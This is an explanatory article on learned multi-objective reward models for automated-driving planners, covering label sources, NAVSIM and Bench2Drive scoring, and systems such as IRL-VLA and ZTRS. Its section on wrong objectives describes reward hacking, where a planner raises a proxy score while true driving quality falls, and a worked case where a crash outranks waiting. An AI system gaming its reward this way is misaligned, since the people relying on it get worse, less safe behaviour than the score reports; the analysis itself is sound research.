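# Learned multi-objective reward models for automated driving, and how they go wrong

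## Background: driving policies, rewards and reward models

A learned multi-objective reward model for automated driving is a neural network that takes a traffic scene and a planned path through it and scores the path separately on each of several goals. These are goals the developers choose, such as avoiding collisions, staying on the road, obeying traffic rules, making progress and keeping the ride smooth. Developers use the scores to train the software that plans the car's path, or to choose among paths the software proposes.

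A car at a junction has to make an unprotected left turn, crossing the opposite lane without a green arrow, while another car approaches from the front. The trained system that maps the car's sensor input to a planned path is the *policy*, or planner. Its output is a *trajectory*, a path with timing. *IRL-VLA* (Jiang, Heng and colleagues, 2025) represents a trajectory as a list of waypoints, each with two coordinates and a heading. In a common setting, also used in *DriveDPO* (2025), eight waypoints cover the next four seconds.

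Suppose the policy proposes three trajectories. The first accelerates hard and clears the junction shortly before the oncoming car arrives. The second waits behind the line until the car has passed. The third rolls forward into the junction, brakes sharply and turns just behind the car. The scores below are invented and are on a scale from 0 to 1.

| Candidate | Safety | Progress | Comfort |
|---|---|---|---|
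| Turn ahead of the oncoming car | 0.4 | 1.0 | 0.6 |
| Wait behind the line | 1.0 | 0.1 | 1.0 |
| Roll forward, brake, turn behind it | 0.9 | 0.6 | 0.3 |

A *reward* is a grade for an action in a given situation, and here the action is the whole trajectory. Each row of the table is a vector reward. Jiao, Qian and colleagues (2025), in *EvaDrive*, write it as R(s, a) = [r₁(s, a), …, r_K(s, a)], where s is the scene, a the trajectory and K the number of objectives. A scalar reward is a single number for each trajectory, and *scalarisation* is the step from the vector to that number, for instance by a weighted sum. With weights of 0.5 for safety, 0.4 for progress and 0.1 for comfort, rolling forward scores highest at 0.72, against 0.66 for turning ahead and 0.64 for waiting. If 0.1 of the weight moves from progress to comfort, waiting scores highest at 0.73, although the scene has not changed.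 The vector shows this trade-off, but the car can drive only one trajectory, so it still needs a rule for choosing one.

The *return* adds up the rewards over time, usually giving later ones less weight: R = Σ γᵗ rₜ, where rₜ is the reward at step t and the discount factor γ lies between 0 and 1. At γ = 0.9, a reward ten steps ahead counts for about a third as much as an immediate one. When a planner treats a four-second trajectory as one action and receives one reward for it, the return equals that reward.

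### Imitation, then reinforcement learning

Most current driving policies learn in two stages. In their survey *Post-Training in End-to-End Autonomous Driving*, Yang, Wang and colleagues (2026) describe the first stage, imitation learning, as supervised learning from recorded human driving. Each training example pairs an observation with what the human driver did next, and training adjusts the policy's parameters to bring its output as close as possible, on average, to the human's.

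The main problem with training a policy to imitate human drivers is that small errors compound once the policy drives. A small steering error puts the car slightly off the lane centre, where human drivers seldom are. The next camera image therefore differs slightly from the training images, the next output is slightly worse, and the car drifts further. *A Reduction of Imitation Learning and Structured Prediction to No-Regret Online Learning* (2010) traced this problem to the difference between the observations in expert demonstrations and those that follow the learner's own mistakes. Examples of recoveries would teach the policy how to get back, but Yang and colleagues note that they are scarce in the data because competent drivers rarely need to recover.

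The imitation loss also sometimes measures the wrong thing, because distance from the recording doesn't show why the driver acted as they did. Two trajectories can be equally far from the human's even if one is smooth and the other brakes and accelerates without reason. In the left turn, if the recorded driver waited, the loss penalises a policy for taking a safe gap.

Reinforcement learning, the usual second stage for the policies discussed here, uses a reward as the training signal instead of the recorded trajectory. The policy proposes several trajectories for a scene, a function scores each one, and the training algorithm makes the better-scoring ones more probable and the others less so. Many methods add a penalty for moving far from the *reference policy*, which is the policy at the end of imitation learning. Developers can also address compounding errors directly by letting the policy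 drive and having an expert, human or software, label the situations it gets into. But reinforcement learning can grade trajectories that no human ever drove, provided the function scores them correctly.

### Why developers learn the reward

The most obvious way to compute such scores is with rules. A program can test the time to collision by projecting the car and its neighbours forward at constant speed and heading and checking whether they would meet within some threshold. This calculation is simple, but it requires the exact position, size and velocity of every road user, and checking whether the car leaves the road requires a map. Annotated recordings contain all this information, but a car in traffic has only estimates from its own sensors. The reward model of Jiang and colleagues instead takes camera images and a trajectory, so it can score trajectories in scenes that nobody has annotated.

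Simulation also takes a lot of computation. For a camera-based policy to learn by driving in a simulator, the simulator has to render new images at each step, and these images differ from real ones. Jiang and colleagues give both problems as reasons for their "reward world model", which avoids rendering. However, its labels still come from a rule-based simulator, so any simplification in how that simulator moves traffic carries over to the model. Their claim to narrow the gap between simulation and reality is therefore stronger for the images than for the behaviour of other drivers.

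Some qualities of driving cannot be written as rules. Yang and colleagues mention whether a lane change is natural and whether a yield is well timed. A developer can instead collect human judgements of these qualities and train a model to predict them. One example Yang and colleagues give is DriveCritic, a vision-language model (a network that processes images and text together) trained on people's choices between pairs of trajectories.

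A neural network reward model also has a technical advantage over a rule, because its gradient can show which small changes to a trajectory would raise the reward. A rule that returns 0 for a collision and 1 otherwise is flat almost everywhere, so it can't provide this information. Jiao and colleagues call their reward model a "differentiable proxy for environment feedback", meaning that training can use the model's gradient to update the planner.

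A trained reward model can serve as a training signal, supplying the rewards for reinforcement learning. The resulting policy may then drive without it. The model can also run in the car as a selector, scoring the policy's candidate trajectories so that the car can follow the best one. *NAVSIM* (2024) reports that the winning entry in the 2024 challenge on its benchmark worked this way. A network predicted sub-scores for a set of sampled trajectories and combined them with a score for similarity to human driving. A selector can only choose among the candidates it receives, so if all three candidates for the left turn were reckless, even a perfect reward model would select a reckless one.

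### Reward models and value functions

Papers on driving use the word "critic" for more than one thing. In most reinforcement learning, a critic is a *value function*, an estimate of how much reward the policy will collect from a given situation onward. Jiao and colleagues use the word for their reward model, which scores a single trajectory. In *Judge, Then Drive* (2026), the critic is a component that detects risks in a trajectory and refines it.

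The training algorithm of Jiang and colleagues uses both a reward model and a value function. The policy samples actions, and the already trained reward model scores them. The value function estimates the expected score. The difference between the actual and expected scores, called the advantage, determines whether an action becomes more or less probable. The algorithm then updates the policy and the value function, but not the reward model. In the left turn, the value function would estimate how well this policy usually does from a standstill at such a junction, and the reward model would score the plan to turn ahead of the oncoming car.

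A poor value function mostly makes learning slower or less stable, because the rewards still define what counts as good, whereas an error in the reward model changes that definition.

### Wrong objectives and wrongly learned ones

The *true objective* is what the designers and the public want from the car, and nobody has written it down in full. A *proxy* is a measurable score used in its place. Every proxy differs from the true objective somewhere, but many differences are harmless. For example, doubling all the scores doesn't change any ranking. *Misspecification* is a difference that changes which behaviour ranks higher.

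Abouelazm, Michel and Zöllner (2024), in *A Review of Reward Functions for Reinforcement Learning*, repeat an example from Knox and colleagues in which a static obstacle blocks the road and the reward function penalizes both lack of progress and collisions. Suppose the penalty is 1 point for every second at a standstill and 100 points for a crash, which ends the episode. Without discounting, crashing immediately gives a higher total reward than waiting for more than 100 seconds. A reward model that learned this function perfectly would therefore rank the crash above the longer wait.

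Now suppose that the developers raise the collision penalty until every crash ranks below every wait, and train a new reward model on the corrected labels. If the training scenes contain hardly any low trailers, the model may still give a good safety score to a path that runs into one. Here the objective is right but the model has learned it wrongly, so more labelled scenes with trailers would help. In the earlier case, more data would only have made the model reproduce a bad ranking more accurately. Comparing predictions with labels can expose an error of learning, at least in the kinds of scene that the test set contains. A wrong objective doesn't show up in that comparison, so someone has to check whether the labels themselves rank behaviour sensibly.

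*Reward hacking*, or exploitation, is optimisation that raises the proxy while the true objective stagnates or falls. It can happen because the objective was wrong or because the reward model learned it wrongly. The term does not imply that the policy intends anything. Training and selection both favour high scores, and a trajectory that the model overrates is more likely to rank first than one it underrates.

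### Two benchmarks: NAVSIM and Bench2Drive

Researchers test policies in two ways. In *open-loop* evaluation, they score a plan against a recording, and the plan doesn't affect what the policy receives next. In *closed-loop* evaluation, the plan moves the car, which changes the next sensor input, so errors can compound as they do on the road.

NAVSIM is near the open-loop end. Its scenes come from OpenScene, a reduced version of the nuPlan dataset of real driving, and include images from eight cameras and a merged point cloud from five laser scanners. The policy receives up to 1.5 seconds of past sensor data, the car's own speed and acceleration, and a command (left, straight or right). It returns one trajectory for the next four seconds and gets no further input. The simulation then uses a simple vehicle model to move the car along this trajectory in a bird's-eye view of the scene, in steps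 of a tenth of a second, while all other road users follow their recorded paths. The Predictive Driver Model Score (PDMS) uses a formula to combine rule-based sub-scores for collisions, staying on the drivable area, time to collision, progress and comfort.

The simulation is *non-reactive*. In the left turn, a real driver might brake for a car that cuts in front, but the replayed car continues exactly as recorded. The test also ends after four seconds, so, as *BLUE* (2026) points out, it does not model long interactions or compounding errors. The original score also leaves out traffic lights and stop signs.

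The standard training set, navtrain, has about 103,000 samples, and the test set, navtest, has about 12,000. The benchmark's developers removed easy scenes, where holding speed and heading constant scored above 0.8. They also removed scenes where the recorded human scored below 0.8, often because of faulty annotations. As reference points, human driving scores about 95 per cent on the remaining scenes, and holding speed and heading constant scores about 22 per cent. The human score is high partly because the developers removed scenes where the human scored poorly.

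*Pseudo-Simulation for Autonomous Driving* (Cao, Hallgarten et al., 2025) introduced NAVSIM v2, which tests the policy in two stages. Stage 1 resembles the older test, except that surrounding vehicles now react through a rule-based driver model, while pedestrians still follow the recording. For stage 2, the developers rendered camera views in advance from places the car might have reached after four seconds, up to two metres to either side of where the human driver ended up. The policy plans again from each view, and the views closest to the endpoint of its first plan count most. The final score is the product of the two stage scores. This design tests whether the policy can recover from a plan that ends off-centre, without needing a simulator that renders images on the fly.

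The score for each stage is the Extended PDMS (EPDMS), which adds terms for driving direction, traffic lights and lane keeping, as well as another comfort term. EPDMS results are not directly comparable across papers, because some are for the harder navhard split and others are not, and a table in Jiang et al. gives navhard scores for stage 1 only.

*Bench2Drive* (Jia et al., 2024) is a fully closed-loop benchmark that runs in CARLA, a driving simulator with computer-generated streets. The policy drives 220 routes of about 150 metres each, among traffic that responds to it. Each route contains one safety-critical situation, such as an unprotected turn or a highway merge. The benchmark gains interaction but loses visual realism, because its images are synthetic.

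Bench2Drive's main metrics are the driving score and the success rate. The driving score combines the share of the route completed with penalties for infractions, according to *Plug-and-Play Traffic Element Awareness for End-to-End Autonomous Driving* (2026). The success rate is the share of routes finished in time and without any infraction. A car that completes the left turn but scrapes the oncoming vehicle keeps part of its driving score on that route but counts as a failure in the success rate, so the two metrics can differ widely for the same policy. Researchers also report efficiency, which compares the car's speed with that of nearby traffic, and "comfortness", which measures smoothness. *Hidden Biases of End-to-End Driving Datasets* (2024) classes Bench2Drive as a "training" benchmark because its test routes are in towns that also appear in the training data. A good score is therefore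 no evidence of how well a policy would drive in a new town.

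## Where the training labels come from

A reward model learns from examples that each pair a scene and a trajectory with a label. Developers can compute the labels with rules, ask people for them, infer them from recordings of human driving, or construct good and bad cases and compare them.

### Scores computed by rules

The program behind NAVSIM's original score, PDMS, takes a trajectory together with the map and annotations of the scene. It returns five subscores between 0 and 1, which *NAVSIM* combines as follows:

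PDMS = NC × DAC × (5·EP + 5·TTC + 2·C) / 12

- NC (no at-fault collisions) is 0 if the car hits a vehicle, pedestrian or cyclist, 0.5 if it hits a static object, and 1 otherwise.
- DAC (drivable-area compliance) is 0 if the car leaves the road and 1 otherwise.
- EP (ego progress, where "ego" means the car under test) divides the car's progress along the route by a reference value, up to a maximum of 1. The reference comes from PDM-Closed, a rule-based planner that works from the annotations and searches for the most progress possible without a collision.
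- TTC (time to collision) is 0 if the projected time to a collision falls below a threshold at any step, and 1 otherwise.
- C (comfort) compares acceleration and jerk, the rate at which acceleration changes, with fixed limits.

The weights of 5, 5 and 2 follow PDM-Closed and the 2023 challenge on the nuPlan dataset. NAVSIM's developers call them robust because the top three entries in their 2024 challenge kept their ranks under equal weights. But that test compared finished planners, and a planner trained to maximise the score could still behave differently under other weights.

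Suppose that turning left ahead of the oncoming car matches the reference progress and is smooth, but fails the time-to-collision check. Its PDMS is 1 × 1 × (5 + 0 + 2)/12, or 0.58. Waiting behind the line achieves a tenth of the reference progress and passes every other check, so it scores (0.5 + 5 + 2)/12, or 0.63. The near miss lowers the turn's score by 5/12, whereas a collision with the oncoming car would make NC, and therefore the whole score, 0. Each subscore can also serve as a label, so a multi-objective reward model doesn't have to learn the combined score.

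The formula applies to one scene at a time. *S2Planner* (2026) warns against applying it to the averaged columns of a results table. In NAVSIM's own results for the baseline that holds speed and heading constant, applying the formula to the averaged subscores gives 17.9 per cent, but the true average PDMS is 20.6.

EPDMS, the score of NAVSIM v2, keeps these checks and adds four more, which Cao and colleagues and *DriveVLA-M0* (2026) define.

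| Added check | Role in the formula | What lowers it |
|---|---|---|
| Driving direction (DDC) | Multiplier: 0, ½ or 1 | Driving against the direction of traffic |
| Traffic lights (TLC) | Multiplier: 0 or 1 | Violating a signal |
| Lane keeping (LK) | Weight 2 | Staying far from the lane centre for too long, except at intersections |
| Extended comfort (EC) | Weight 2 | Differences in acceleration and jerk between plans for successive frames |

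The old comfort check becomes history comfort (HC), which, as *ActWorld-JEPA* (2026) explains, also takes into account how the car was moving before the plan began. *SparseDriveV2* (2026) writes out the full formula, here with HC for the comfort term:

EPDMS = NC × DAC × DDC × TLC × (5·EP + 5·TTC + 2·LK + 2·HC + 2·EC) / 16

Extended comfort is an awkward training label for a reward model that scores one trajectory at a time, because its value depends on two plans. The same trajectory can pass or fail depending on what the planner proposed in the neighbouring frame.

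EPDMS also has a filter that compares the planner with the recorded driver. As *HMAD* (2025) describes it, the planner automatically gets 1 on any check where the human driver scored 0, and otherwise gets its own score. A planner therefore isn't penalised for crossing into the opposite lane to pass an obstacle when the human did the same. The filter also removes false alarms caused by faulty annotations. Cao and colleagues acknowledge that it may hide real failures, since human drivers sometimes drive unsafely. It also makes labels harder to learn, because the same manoeuvre can get different labels in two similar scenes if one driver crossed the line and the other waited. A reward model that receives only images and a trajectory has no information about what the driver did. Published scores also vary with the version of the filter, and *DriveFuture* (2026) reports results from before and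 after a correction to it under separate names.

Rule-based labels are easy to produce and repeatable, but they leave out anything without an annotation or a threshold. NC mostly ignores cars that hit the ego vehicle from behind, which is sensible when replayed traffic can't brake in response to it. But a model trained on these labels gets little signal that braking hard in front of a close follower is dangerous.

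The progress label has a different weakness. Human drivers on NAVSIM's test set average 87.5 per cent on progress and almost 100 on every other check, so they lose nearly all their points for being slower than PDM-Closed. That planner is a questionable standard for ordinary driving because, in tests by Cao and colleagues, it scored only 36 per cent on extended comfort in the first stage and 30 per cent in the second.

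### Human judgement

Fixed thresholds can go wrong when a delivery van is stopped in the lane. Suppose one trajectory moves partly out of the lane to pass the van, and scores 0.9 for progress and 0 for lane keeping. Another stays in the lane behind the van and scores 0.6 for progress. If both get full marks on everything else, EPDMS without the filter gives 0.84 to the first and 0.88 to the second, although most drivers would probably pass the van.

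*DriveCritic* (Song, Li and colleagues, 2025) examined scenes in which recorded human drivers scored badly. The lane-keeping score is 0 when the car stays more than half a metre from the lane centre for over two seconds, but human drivers did this on purpose to avoid obstacles. They also gave up progress to be careful. Song and colleagues saw no accepted scale for grading such trade-offs, so they used comparisons between two trajectories.

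The standard way to turn comparisons into scores is the Bradley–Terry model of 1952, which, according to *Comparison-Based Ordinal Learning for Proactive Driving Risk Assessment* (2026), underlies many methods for learning from preferences. It gives each trajectory a score r and assumes that a person prefers A to B with probability

P(A preferred to B) = 1 / (1 + e^(−(r_A − r_B)))

If two trajectories have equal scores, the probability that an annotator prefers the first is 0.5. It rises to 0.73 if the first scores 1 higher and to 0.95 if it scores 3 higher. To train the reward model, a developer uses the network to compute r for both trajectories in each pair and minimises −log P, where P is the probability of the choice the annotator made. This still works when annotators disagree. If 73 per cent of them prefer trajectory A to B, the best fit gives A a score 1 higher than B's.

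Only the difference between scores enters the formula, so adding 10 to every score in a scene changes nothing. The comparisons can show that waiting is better than rolling forward, but not whether either is safe. An overall choice also doesn't show which objective led to it. A developer would need separate comparisons for safety and comfort to train a score for each.

The DriveCritic dataset has 5,730 pairs, each containing the human driver's trajectory and one from a fixed collection. In 3,289 pairs, one trajectory keeps its lane better and the other makes more progress. In the other 2,441, only progress differs. The main author alone labelled all 1,166 test pairs, after discarding those too ambiguous to judge. For the 4,564 training pairs, Song and colleagues marked the human's trajectory as better whenever the two differed in lane keeping. GPT-5, a language model from OpenAI, labelled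 the remaining training pairs, after its labels matched the author's on 82 per cent of the test pairs that differed only in progress.

They then trained a 7-billion-parameter vision-language model to choose between two trajectories. It receives images from three front-facing cameras, an overhead map with both trajectories, the car's speed and acceleration, and the progress and lane-keeping subscores. It outputs written reasoning and a choice, so a developer who wants a numerical reward has to derive one from its choices. The trained model agreed with the author on 76.0 per cent of the test pairs. A smaller image classifier trained on the same data reached 64.8 per cent, GPT-5 without special training 55.2 per cent, and EPDMS 41.4 per cent.

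The low figure for EPDMS is weak evidence of how the metric performs in ordinary traffic, because Song and colleagues chose the pairs from scenes where it seemed to fail. They also appear to have computed EPDMS without the filter, since human drivers average 0.87 on lane keeping in their test data and the filter would have raised that to 1. With the filter, EPDMS would have ignored lane keeping wherever the human had left the lane, and would probably have matched the author's choices more often.

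The author preferred the human's trajectory in 608 of 663 lane-keeping pairs and 304 of 503 progress pairs. Always choosing the human's trajectory would therefore match the author's labels in 78 per cent of pairs, slightly more than the trained model's 76 per cent. The model isn't told which trajectory came from the human, but it may have learned to recognise human driving, which would help on this test without requiring any judgement about the scene. When Song and colleagues swapped the order of the two trajectories, the model chose the same one in 81.8 per cent of pairs, so its choices depended partly on the order. They did not measure agreement between annotators, so nobody knows how often a second expert would have matched the first.

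Waymo, which operates robotaxis, collected ratings instead of choices. *WOD-E2E* (Xu, Lin and colleagues, 2025) describes 4,021 recorded segments of 20 seconds each, selected for rare events such as a falling scooter or a flock of birds on the road. PDMS is hard to compute in such scenes because it needs the position and future path of every obstacle, whereas a human rater can work from the video.

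For each segment, a rater finds the moment when the event becomes visible. A motion-prediction model generates up to 64 trajectories from that moment, software narrows these down, usually to fewer than 12, and the rater picks three different ones, at least one of which is good. Each starts with 10 points. The rater deducts 2 points for a problem with safety, legality or reaction time and 1 for unnecessary braking or inefficiency, and may deduct more when several faults coincide. A trajectory with a single safety violation would keep 8 points under the basic deductions alone, whereas PDMS gives 0 to any at-fault collision with another road user.

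The *rater feedback score* extends these ratings to new trajectories. It compares the planner's position with each rated trajectory after three and five seconds and computes

score = rating × 0.1^max(d − 1, 0)

where d is the distance error divided by the permitted error, taking whichever of the lengthwise and sideways ratios is larger. At higher speeds, the permitted errors are 4 metres lengthwise and 1 metre sideways after three seconds, and 7.2 and 1.8 metres after five. They shrink to half of that at walking pace. The best score among the three rated trajectories counts, and the final result is the average over the two times, with a minimum of 4. For a trajectory rated 10, an error of 1.2 times the permitted distance at both times reduces the score to 6.3, and an error of 1.4 times already brings it down to the minimum.

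Because of that minimum, bad trajectories can get the same score as each other and as merely unusual ones. In one example from Xu and colleagues, the planner turns right where all three rated trajectories turn left, and scores 4. A sensible manoeuvre that no rater had considered would also score 4, as would an exact copy of a trajectory rated 2.

Xu and colleagues tested the score by adding features that should improve a planner, such as more cameras and training on rare events. The score rose with each addition, but only from 7.14 to 7.39 in total. There are also few ratings for training a reward model. Waymo released 1,437 rated trajectories from the 479 validation segments and kept the ratings for the test segments private.

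### Recorded human driving

Recordings of human driving are far more plentiful than ratings. *Inverse reinforcement learning* uses them by searching for a reward function under which the recorded behaviour would be the best choice, or close to it. This definition isn't enough on its own, because a reward of zero for everything makes every behaviour optimal. A common solution is to assume that drivers choose better trajectories more often:

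P(a | s) = e^r(s, a) / Σ e^r(s, a′)

Here a is the trajectory the human drove in scene s, and the sum runs over all candidate trajectories a′. Training adjusts r to make the human's trajectory more probable, which raises its score and lowers the scores of the others, especially those that currently score high. With only two candidates, the formula is the Bradley–Terry formula with the human's trajectory as the winner.

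The label here is the driver's choice, and the method treats everything the driver didn't choose as probably worse. In the left turn, waiting because of a conversation with a passenger provides the same evidence as waiting because the gap is too small. The effects of such distractions can average out across many recordings, but a habit that most drivers share, such as following too closely, becomes part of the reward. Jiang and colleagues also describe their reward world model as inverse reinforcement learning, although its labels are scores from a simulator.

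The harder problem is that the recordings contain almost only good driving. Suppose every recorded driver stays at least two seconds from a collision. The data then fit a two-second minimum and a half-second minimum equally well, because no recording breaks either rule. Someone learning rules from such data has to either add a preference for strict rules over loose ones or supply bad trajectories from elsewhere.

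*FLoRA* (Xiong, Eappen and Jagannathan, 2025) learns scoring rules from nuPlan recordings despite this problem. It expresses the rules in temporal logic, a formal language with operators such as "always" and "eventually" for describing sequences of events. One such rule is that a car with a safe time to collision should always respect the comfort limits. Training adjusts both the parameters, such as what counts as a safe time to collision, and the logical structure that connects the conditions. Learning the structure is useful because the relations between traffic rules are hard to write down by hand. For example, a car may be allowed to exceed the speed limit to overtake.

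Xiong and colleagues report that in closed-loop simulation their learned rules selected better plans than expert-designed rules and neural network scoring models did. A developer can also read the rules and notice a strange one, which is difficult with a neural network's parameters. But the rules can only combine quantities that someone has already defined, such as speed or time to collision, so more recordings won't help them capture a quality of driving that has no such measure.

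### Constructed comparisons

Developers can also produce the missing bad driving themselves in a simulator, where a crash does no real damage. *RELACS*, by Çakar, Hamdan and colleagues, does this in CARLA. Its dataset contains both expert driving and *counterfactuals*, which are versions of a situation in which the car instead goes left, right or straight on, or fails to brake. The simulator provides a score for each version.

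Their reward model takes a short video from the car and predicts four things: a penalty for infractions, the value of the current state, the distance covered and a set of subtasks. In their examples, it identifies specific faults such as leaving the road or hitting a vehicle. On test videos from the CARLA simulator, its scores had a rank correlation of 0.80 with the simulator's own, where 1 means the same order and 0 means no relation. On real driving videos from YouTube, the correlation was 0.66. Two earlier methods score driving by how probable it is under a video-prediction model, so unexpected events lower the score even when the driving is good. Their correlations on the YouTube videos were 0.15 and −0.25.

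The averages for the YouTube videos are less reassuring than the correlation. Near crashes averaged 0.82, much closer to expert driving (0.92) than to crashes (0.54), so a planner that learned from these scores would be penalized only slightly for near misses. In CARLA, the model scored the worst driving too high, averaging 0.37 on videos that the simulator had scored between 0 and 0.2. RELACS also scores videos of driving that has already happened, so a simulator or generative model would have to produce a video of a proposed trajectory before RELACS could score it.

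Tian, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *Data-Driven Risk Fields for Safer End-to-End Autonomous Driving*, compare locations on the map instead of trajectories. Their system, DRiF, learns to map the risk of each location near the car. Nobody can measure the true risk of a location, and hand-written risk formulas depend on coefficients that are hard to justify, so Tian and colleagues use such formulas only to decide which of two locations is riskier.

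For each frame, their program samples 300 locations and sorts the risky ones into three classes. The highest class contains places where the car and another road user may be at the same time. Next come places where their paths cross at different times, and last come places that another road user is likely to occupy. A location in a higher class always counts as riskier, and within a class the formula's value decides unless the two values are nearly equal. The label y is +1 if location i is riskier than location j and −1 if it is safer. Training minimises

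loss = max(0, γ − y(r_i − r_j))

where r is the predicted risk and γ is the required gap. With γ = 1, a correctly ordered pair with a gap of 0.2 still has a loss of 0.8, and the loss disappears once the gap reaches 1. Unlike the Bradley–Terry loss, this one stops pushing two scores apart when they are far enough apart.

Tian and colleagues also trained a version that learned the formula's numerical values. On Bench2Drive it reached a driving score of 85.41, about the same as the 85.65 of TransFuser++ with four input frames, the strongest existing planner in their comparison. The version trained on orderings reached 88.78 and completed about 167 of the 220 routes successfully, against 155 for the version trained on values. Since both versions started from the same hand-written rules, the result suggests that the order of the risks was more reliable than their size. The orderings still reflect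 only the three kinds of risk that the rules cover, which Tian and colleagues describe as a simplified selection for testing the idea in CARLA.

DRiF's effect on collisions depended on how many frames the planner received. With four frames, DRiF collided on 35 routes, compared with 50 for TransFuser++. With one frame, DRiF collided on 56 routes, compared with 45 for TransFuser++, even though DRiF's driving score was slightly higher.

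## How one model scores several objectives

Most reward models for driving have the same basic structure, whatever the source of their labels. One network processes the scene and the trajectory, and several small output networks, or *heads*, each predict the score for one objective.

### From waypoints to scores

To score the plan to turn left ahead of the oncoming car, the reward model first converts the camera images into a bird's-eye-view feature map. This is a grid over the ground around the automated car, and each cell holds a list of numbers describing that place. Training adjusts the network until these numbers are useful for predicting the scores, without anyone deciding what they mean.

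The network in Jiang and colleagues' reward model then reads the grid's features at the trajectory's waypoints, which for the left turn lie at the stop line, in the middle of the junction and in the side street. It combines these features into a single vector, the trajectory feature, so two trajectories through the same scene produce different vectors. The oncoming car is harder to account for, because the images show where it is now, but a collision would happen two or three seconds later in a cell that is still empty. That cell's features therefore have to reflect where nearby cars are heading as well as what the cell contains now.

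Each head is a small network of a few layers that turns the trajectory feature into one prediction. Jiang and colleagues use eight heads, one for each EPDMS check except extended comfort, and the loss depends on the kind of label:

- Drivable area, traffic lights, time to collision, lane keeping and history comfort are pass-or-fail checks. The head outputs a probability p of passing, and the loss is −log p if the trajectory passes and −log(1 − p) if it fails. This is binary cross-entropy.
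- Collisions and driving direction can score 0, 0.5 or 1. The head outputs a probability for each value, and the loss is −log of the probability it gave to the correct one.
- Progress can take any value between 0 and 1, so the loss is the squared difference between prediction and label.

If the time-to-collision head gives the left turn a 0.9 probability of passing, the loss is 0.11 when the turn passes and 2.30 when it fails. Confident mistakes therefore change the network much more than confident correct predictions do.

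Sharing one scene network among the heads saves computation, and labels for one objective can improve features that another head uses. But the heads can also share errors. If the feature map contains no trace of a dark car at dusk, the heads for collisions and time to collision will both give the left turn a high score, so their agreement is weak evidence that the turn is safe.

### Scoring a fixed set of trajectories

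Multi-target scoring of this kind began with Hydra-MDP, a 2024 planner. Earlier planners of its type chose from a fixed set of trajectories and scored each one by its distance from the trajectory the human drove, according to *ZTRS* (Li, Yao and colleagues, 2025). Hydra-MDP learned to predict several rule-based metrics as well, so a trajectory that no human drove could still score well. A fixed set makes this easier because a program can compute the rule-based scores for every trajectory in every training scene once, in advance.

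Li and colleagues used such a set to train a planner, ZTRS, without imitation. They obtained the set's 16,384 four-second trajectories by clustering recorded driving from nuPlan. Human driving thus still determines which trajectories the planner can choose from, although it is given no label for what the human did in a particular scene.

ZTRS represents each trajectory and each part of a wide front-camera image as a vector, without using a bird's-eye-view grid. A mechanism called attention lets each trajectory vector draw information from the image vectors most relevant to it. Scoring heads then predict the EPDMS subscores, while a separate policy head assigns a probability to each trajectory. The planner picks the trajectory with the highest weighted average of all these outputs.

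The policy head learns by reinforcement learning. Many methods sample a few trajectories and adjust their probabilities, but here the score of every trajectory is already known, so Li and colleagues adjust all 16,384 together. The gradient is

g = Σ Ψ(s, a) ∇π(a | s)

where the sum runs over all trajectories a, π(a | s) is the probability of a trajectory in scene s, and Ψ is its normalised score, which is positive for above-average trajectories and negative for the others. With this method, ZTRS reached an EPDMS of 85.3 on navtest, against 75.0 when training used only a sampled trajectory at each step. Imitating the single highest-scoring trajectory also did badly, at 76.7, because many trajectories in a scene score almost equally well and the choice of one as the target is close to arbitrary.

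The same network scored 86.2 when trained to imitate the human driver, so the planner did slightly worse on these scenes without imitation. On the harder navhard split, ZTRS scored 45.5, just above the 45.3 of the best imitation-based planner in the comparison. But for that result, Li and colleagues let the planner choose from only 8,192 trajectories, and with the full set it scored 43.4. The smaller set lowers the navtest score from 85.3 to 82.0, so no single setting produced both reported results.

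Another experiment by Li and colleagues shows what can happen when the reward leaves out an objective. ZTRS scored only 53.8 on extended comfort when its reward had no penalty for failing that check. They then subtracted 0.2 from a trajectory's reward whenever it broke the extended comfort limits relative to the plan for the previous frame. Extended comfort rose to 77.2, but progress fell from 89.3 to 84.1.

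### Reinforcement learning on predicted scores

IRL-VLA, a planner from Jiang and colleagues at Bosch and several Chinese universities, learns first by imitation and then by reinforcement learning on scores predicted by a reward model. They left extended comfort out of the reward model because computing it takes two simulations per scene.

The reward model needs examples of bad trajectories as well as good ones. Jiang and colleagues get some of them from the planner, a *diffusion model* that starts from a noisy trajectory and removes the noise in several steps. They record the trajectory and its NAVSIM scores at every step, so the data include rough early versions as well as the finished plan. They also cluster human driving into sets of between 32 and 8,192 typical trajectories, and vary the car's starting position and heading within each scene.

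Jiang and colleagues describe the reward as a weighted sum of the eight predictions, with weights that follow EPDMS. But EPDMS multiplies by the scores for collisions, drivable area, driving direction and traffic lights instead of adding them, so it has no weights for these four. Their description therefore doesn't specify how much reward a trajectory loses for a predicted collision.

They then trained the planner with PPO, a standard reinforcement learning algorithm, while keeping a KL penalty and an imitation loss in the objective. The scores below are for the first stage of navhard.

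| Check | After imitation | After reinforcement learning |
|---|---|---|
| No at-fault collisions | 98.3 | 96.9 |
| Drivable area | 92.4 | 91.3 |
| Driving direction | 99.3 | 99.1 |
| Traffic lights | 99.5 | 99.6 |
| Progress | 83.9 | 96.2 |
| Time to collision | 97.1 | 96.2 |
| Lane keeping | 98.9 | 98.0 |
| History comfort | 97.6 | 97.3 |
| Extended comfort | 76.0 | 72.4 |
| **EPDMS** | **74.4** | **74.9** |

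Progress rose by 12.3 points. It has a weight of 5 out of 16, so this alone would add about 3.8 points to the weighted part of EPDMS. The total rose by only 0.5 points because every other score except traffic lights fell. The collision score fell by 1.4 points, which nearly doubled its gap to a perfect score, from 1.7 to 3.1 points.

Extended comfort fell by 3.6 points, more than any other check, as one might expect for an objective missing from the reward. Its absence can't explain the lower collision score, because collisions had their own head. The combined reward may have given progress too much weight, or the collision head may have overrated some of the faster trajectories the planner had learned to propose. Comparing the head's predictions with the simulator's scores for those trajectories would help distinguish these explanations, but Jiang and colleagues report only the planner's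 performance, not the reward model's accuracy.

The gain also depends on the weight of the imitation loss. EPDMS was 74.9 with a weight of 0.5, 73.9 with a weight of 1, and 73.4 with a weight of 0.1. With the last two weights, reinforcement learning produced a worse planner than imitation alone. The collision and extended comfort scores fell with all three.

### Scores written as text

A vision-language model can write its scores as text, without a separate head for each objective. In *DriveReward*, Chen, Li and colleagues (2026) trained such a model at Xiaomi and Tsinghua University. It scores seven objectives: the five PDMS checks, command following and legality.

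PDMS can give a high score to a car that drives safely straight ahead when it should have turned off. The command-following score addresses this gap by giving a trajectory 1 if its endpoint is within a set sideways distance of the human driver's endpoint, and 0 otherwise. However, this rule can also penalise a car that follows the command. If the human driver waited at the junction, a car that completes a commanded left turn ends many metres to the side of the driver's endpoint, so it could score 0.

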